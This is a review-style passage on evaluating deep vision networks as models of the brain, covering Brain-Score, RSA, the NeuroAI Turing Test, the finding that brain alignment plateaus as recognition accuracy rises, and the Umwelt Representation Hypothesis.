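Schaeffer et al. (2024) argue in *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?* that researchers who pick models by their linear encoding scores mostly rediscover general properties of linear regression. One possible influence on these scores is the number of independent directions along which a network's features vary, since more directions give the regression more ways to fit the brain data. Bowers and colleagues cite a study in which this number predicted brain scores regardless of how the network was trained, but several other datasets show no such relation.

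RSA scores can mislead too. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, an August 2026 study, each image's brightness alone correlated with the dissimilarities in V1 at 0.054, while an untrained network scored 0.053. Both values are tiny, and V1 is far from the object areas where ecoset helped, but they show why small gains in RSA need to be compared with what a trivial measurement can achieve. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) argues that regression suits responses that are weighted sums of a model's features, while other responses may depend on how similar the images are to one another. If so, the disagreement between RSA and linear encoding over ecoset can't be settled by treating either method as better in general.

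### Swapping the backgrounds

Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, ran a controlled experiment on existing data, using 3,200 images of objects on random backgrounds from one of Brain-Score's IT tests. After fitting the regression as usual, they tested it on 168 pairs of images, each showing the same object in the same pose on two different backgrounds. The network received either the image the monkey had seen (the control condition) or the other image in the pair (the swap condition). For all four networks, swapping the images reduced explained variance by more than half.

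Malhotra and Bowers seem right to conclude that the score is a poor measure of object recognition, since much of it depends on things outside the object. But the backgrounds were random, so they carried no information about the object, and background features could improve the predictions only if the monkeys' neurons also responded to the background. The result therefore doesn't show that the networks used the background in place of the object, as the grass detector does.

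Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) make a similar reply in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. They write that IT cortex is known to carry information about more than an object's category, so a good model of IT ought to predict background responses too. A direct check would be to predict one monkey's responses from another monkey's responses to the swapped picture, instead of from the network's. If the accuracy of that prediction also fell by half, the drop would not be evidence against the networks. The recordings come from two monkeys who saw the same images, so the check may not need a new experiment.

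### Replies from the modellers

The journal version of the critique, *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), appeared with 29 commentaries. In one, James DiCarlo and colleagues, including Yamins and Schrimpf, defended Brain-Score and the practice of testing models on photographs. They objected that Bowers and colleagues had offered no better model. They argued that a theory of one visual illusion, tested on specially drawn figures, covers almost none of the images people can see, and doubted that many such theories together would add up to a model of vision.

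They also began turning the psychological findings in the critique into Brain-Score tests. The first test concerns how people perceive the arrangement of an object's parts, and some networks already scored within the noise ceiling of the human data. Two of the other studies had no human results to compare with. Three more measured things such as reaction times, and there was no standard way to predict these from a network.

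In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues denied that they wanted to abandon deep networks. They called the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry", and pointed to older models that take only line drawings but explain how people perceive the parts of an object. They agreed with several commentators that networks should be trained on images closer to human experience, and said they were changing the training images in their own work. But they warned that training on naturalistic images without controlled experiments would only produce more networks that nobody understands.

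The two sides are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests, since a controlled experiment can become a Brain-Score test if the site reports the conditions separately. Averaging the conditions hides the differences between them. Bowers and colleagues note that when Brain-Score adopted the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues, it combined the results into one overall behavioural score. Mehrer and colleagues looked in more detail, checking which pictures accounted for ecoset's gain.

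### Better recognition, worse alignment

Linsley and colleagues found that brain alignment had stopped rising on all three benchmarks they examined, even as networks became more accurate. This suggests that good recognition does not require processing images the way the brain does.

The first test was Brain-Score's, which uses recordings from monkey IT. Alignment rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the neural variance, and then fell. The second test used recordings from monkeys that looked at different places in natural images, which gave a map of each neuron's activity across the picture. The study tested hundreds of networks from a public library, all with final training on ImageNet. It measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph, on which five people had also been tested. About 30%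 of the networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, was no better aligned with IT than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

The third benchmark tests whether networks rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts they thought most useful for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared the resulting maps with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match was a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks, which accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched the human maps much less closely, and some relied on background textures or writing in the picture.

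Scores on the first benchmark peak at an accuracy only slightly below that of the ResNet-50 Taesiri and colleagues tested, and that network misclassified most ObjectNet images. The networks that best predict monkey IT are therefore probably brittle, which makes it hard to use one score to measure both robustness and resemblance to the brain.

The levelling off is better established than the fall. Gokce and Schrimpf, who trained their own networks under controlled conditions, found that neural alignment levelled off but saw no general decline. Linsley and colleagues compared networks that differ in many ways at once, and the lines they drew through the first benchmark follow the best-aligned networks at each level of accuracy. When they related alignment to each network's design and training, a larger training set went with better alignment to IT among the less accurate networks. Among the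 more accurate ones, neither the variety of the training data nor any design feature explained the differences in alignment.

They propose training large networks on "biologically grounded data diets", with learning rules to match. They suggest using software that builds realistic 3D scenes from photographs to generate long, controllable sequences of the views an infant might see. They concede that smaller attempts have had mixed results, but suspect that larger ones will work better. The three benchmarks don't test this. Deep networks can, however, be pushed towards human strategies by other means. Training them on the ClickMe maps as well as ImageNet's labels brought their choice of features closer to people's and improved their match to IT.

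The abstract for *Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a CVPR plenary talk in June 2026, mentions preliminary results in which training on naturalistic video of objects changing position and shape, with a suitable learning objective, made networks' visual strategies markedly more human-like. It gives no figures. Aw and colleagues, by contrast, saw no gain in brain alignment from children's video.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

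Brains differ from one person to another and from one monkey to another, so one brain may predict another no better than a model that explains half the explainable variance. Feather and colleagues propose using this agreement between brains as the standard. A model passes their NeuroAI Turing Test if it resembles each brain as closely as the brains resemble one another.

Let $X_i$ be the responses of brain $i$ to a set of images, $X_m$ the model's responses to the same images, and $\mathcal{M}$ any measure of alignment, such as linear encoding or RSA. The test compares two sets of scores:

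$$\Delta_{\text{brains}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_i, X_j) : i \neq j\} \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = \{\mathcal{M}(X_m, X_i)\}$$

The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between its scores for predicting people's brain responses and the scores for predicting one person's responses from another's, and the model's scores are not systematically worse. In an invented example with three people, the person-to-person scores range from 0.52 to 0.60, and the model's scores are 0.54, 0.56 and 0.57. The model passes, even if the noise ceiling for each person is 0.9. A complete model must also pass the same kind of test on behaviour, which rules out a network that recognises objects far better than people do.

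By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some familiar tests. Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on the classic monkey IT recordings, and a similar level on human fMRI responses to natural images. They recommend moving to harder data instead of trying to gain the last few points. Given these results, Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau of 0.48 may look less like a failure of ImageNet and ecoset, though the two scores are calculated differently.

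The test can also be too easy to pass. With two monkeys, each set contains two scores, and there are only six ways to divide four scores into two pairs. Even if both of the model's scores are worse than both of the monkeys', the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/6, so no model can fail the significance test. The judgement then depends entirely on the second condition. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that small or noisy datasets lower the agreement between brains and let many models pass. They add that a model might even legitimately exceed that agreement by resembling an average brain more closely than any individual brain does. For both problems, they recommend more data, more varied images and more than one measure.

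### Patterns across brain regions

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, April 2026) applied this standard and then made it stricter. The team compared 47 models with 19 visual areas, using fMRI recordings from ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, had the highest scores overall. In most areas, several models with quite different designs and training, including CLIP, scored so close to it that the team counted them as equal.

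In linear encoding, the best models reached or exceeded the agreement between two people's brains in almost every area, but in RSA they did not. Someone who saw only the linear encoding result might conclude that the models resemble a person's brain as closely as another person's brain does.

Höfling and colleagues then asked how a model that matches one area relates to all the others. One person's V1 predicts another person's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant ones poorly. The scores for all the areas form a pattern, which the team found to be stable across people and distinctive for each area. A network layer that really resembles V1 should produce the same pattern. With invented numbers for four areas:

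| Predictor | V1 | V2 | V4 | Later ventral area | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | – |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.17 |

Both models score 0.9 for V1, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. But Model B also predicts everything else very well, so it is a poor model of V1 specifically.

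Every real model fell short of the human patterns, and those with the best ordinary scores often did badly. The V-JEPA models, which were among the worst, predicted V1 and higher areas about equally well in linear encoding. Höfling and colleagues conclude that such a model can be useful for predicting brain activity without working as the brain does.

One reason for caution is that fMRI blurs the signals of neighbouring areas, which could make any two people's patterns more alike in a way that no network could imitate. The team found that the patterns resembled maps of the nerve fibres connecting the areas, significantly for six of them. But neighbouring areas also tend to have more connections with each other, so this doesn't rule out blurring as the explanation.

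The study gives only weak evidence about the effect of training images. Of its 47 models, 26 were trained on different tasks using the same four million pictures of indoor scenes, and these consistently scored lowest. That fits Conwell and colleagues' finding that the training images matter more than the task. None of the models were trained on ecoset or children's video, so these results cannot show whether more human-like visual experience would improve the pattern.

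### Universal dimensions

Chen and Bonner broke the features of diverse networks into independent dimensions and measured how well other networks could predict each one. They call a dimension universal if most of the other networks can predict it. They also measured how well the fMRI responses of eight people to 872 photographs predicted each dimension. Only a few dimensions were universal, and these were also the ones that best matched the brain, which may explain why so many models get similar brain alignment scores.

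Most dimensions were specific to one network and absent from the brain. A dimension's universality correlated with its similarity to the brain at 0.65 across networks with different designs and at 0.68 across networks with different training tasks. Shared dimensions tend to be those along which the images vary most, which explains part of these correlations, but correlations of 0.40 and 0.32 remained after controlling for this. The shared dimensions of late layers grouped images by meaning, with clusters for people, sports, animals and food. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but these were mainly simple ones, such as broad areas of light and dark, and matched the brain much less well.

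Chen and Bonner acknowledge that their main comparisons varied the starting weights, design and task but kept the training images the same within each group. These results therefore don't show that the visual diet matters little. In an analysis they call preliminary, they compared networks trained separately on objects, complex scenes, faces and places. The networks still shared some dimensions, and these again matched the brain best. Chen and Bonner don't claim that differences between networks are meaningless.

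### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

*Umwelt* is a biologist's term for the world as a particular animal perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't see. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system's features depend on its Umwelt, which for a network includes its training images, design and task. On this account, networks resemble human brains because people made them to fit a human world. People took the photographs, chose what to put in the middle of them and named the categories. Tim Kietzmann, who helped to build ecoset, is one of the paper's senior researchers.

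If they are right, researchers have hardly made the comparison that would show whether visual diet matters. ImageNet, COCO and most video collections are all human records of human surroundings, so networks trained on them may differ too little in visual diet to show its effect.

Bosch and colleagues argue against the claim that all capable systems converge on one best description of the world and that any remaining differences are errors. This is a stronger claim than Chen and Bonner's. Bosch and colleagues cite systematic differences between species, between individuals, and between networks and people, such as networks' preference for texture. This evidence counts against complete convergence, but it is weaker against the idea of a shared core, which would leave room for such differences. They also accept that some features may be common to all animals.

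The two views part company over a network with a very different visual history, such as one trained only on satellite images or on video from a camera that follows a bee:

| | Universal features | Umwelt Representation Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Match to human brains | nearly as good as an ordinary network's, given enough data and capacity | partial, because it shares only what the two histories have in common |
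| Effect of more training images of the same unusual kind | the match keeps improving | a gap remains |
| Two networks with the same unusual history | differ from people in unrelated ways | differ from people in the same ways |

Raugel and colleagues' networks come closest to testing the two views so far. Training on satellite images or pictures of cells improved brain alignment, which fits the first view, but training on everyday photographs improved it more. That larger gain fits the second view, unless it only reflects the kind of pictures people saw in the scanner.

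Training a network on a child's head-camera video can't show which view is right, because the child lives in the same human world as the people who took ImageNet's photographs, so both views predict that the network will match human brains fairly well. The Umwelt view gives some reason to expect a better match when the training data is closer to human experience, but a small improvement would be hard to distinguish from the effects of having more or less data. A more informative experiment would train several network designs on satellite images alone, increase the number of images in steps, and look for dimensions that these networks share with one another but not with networks trained on everyday photographs.
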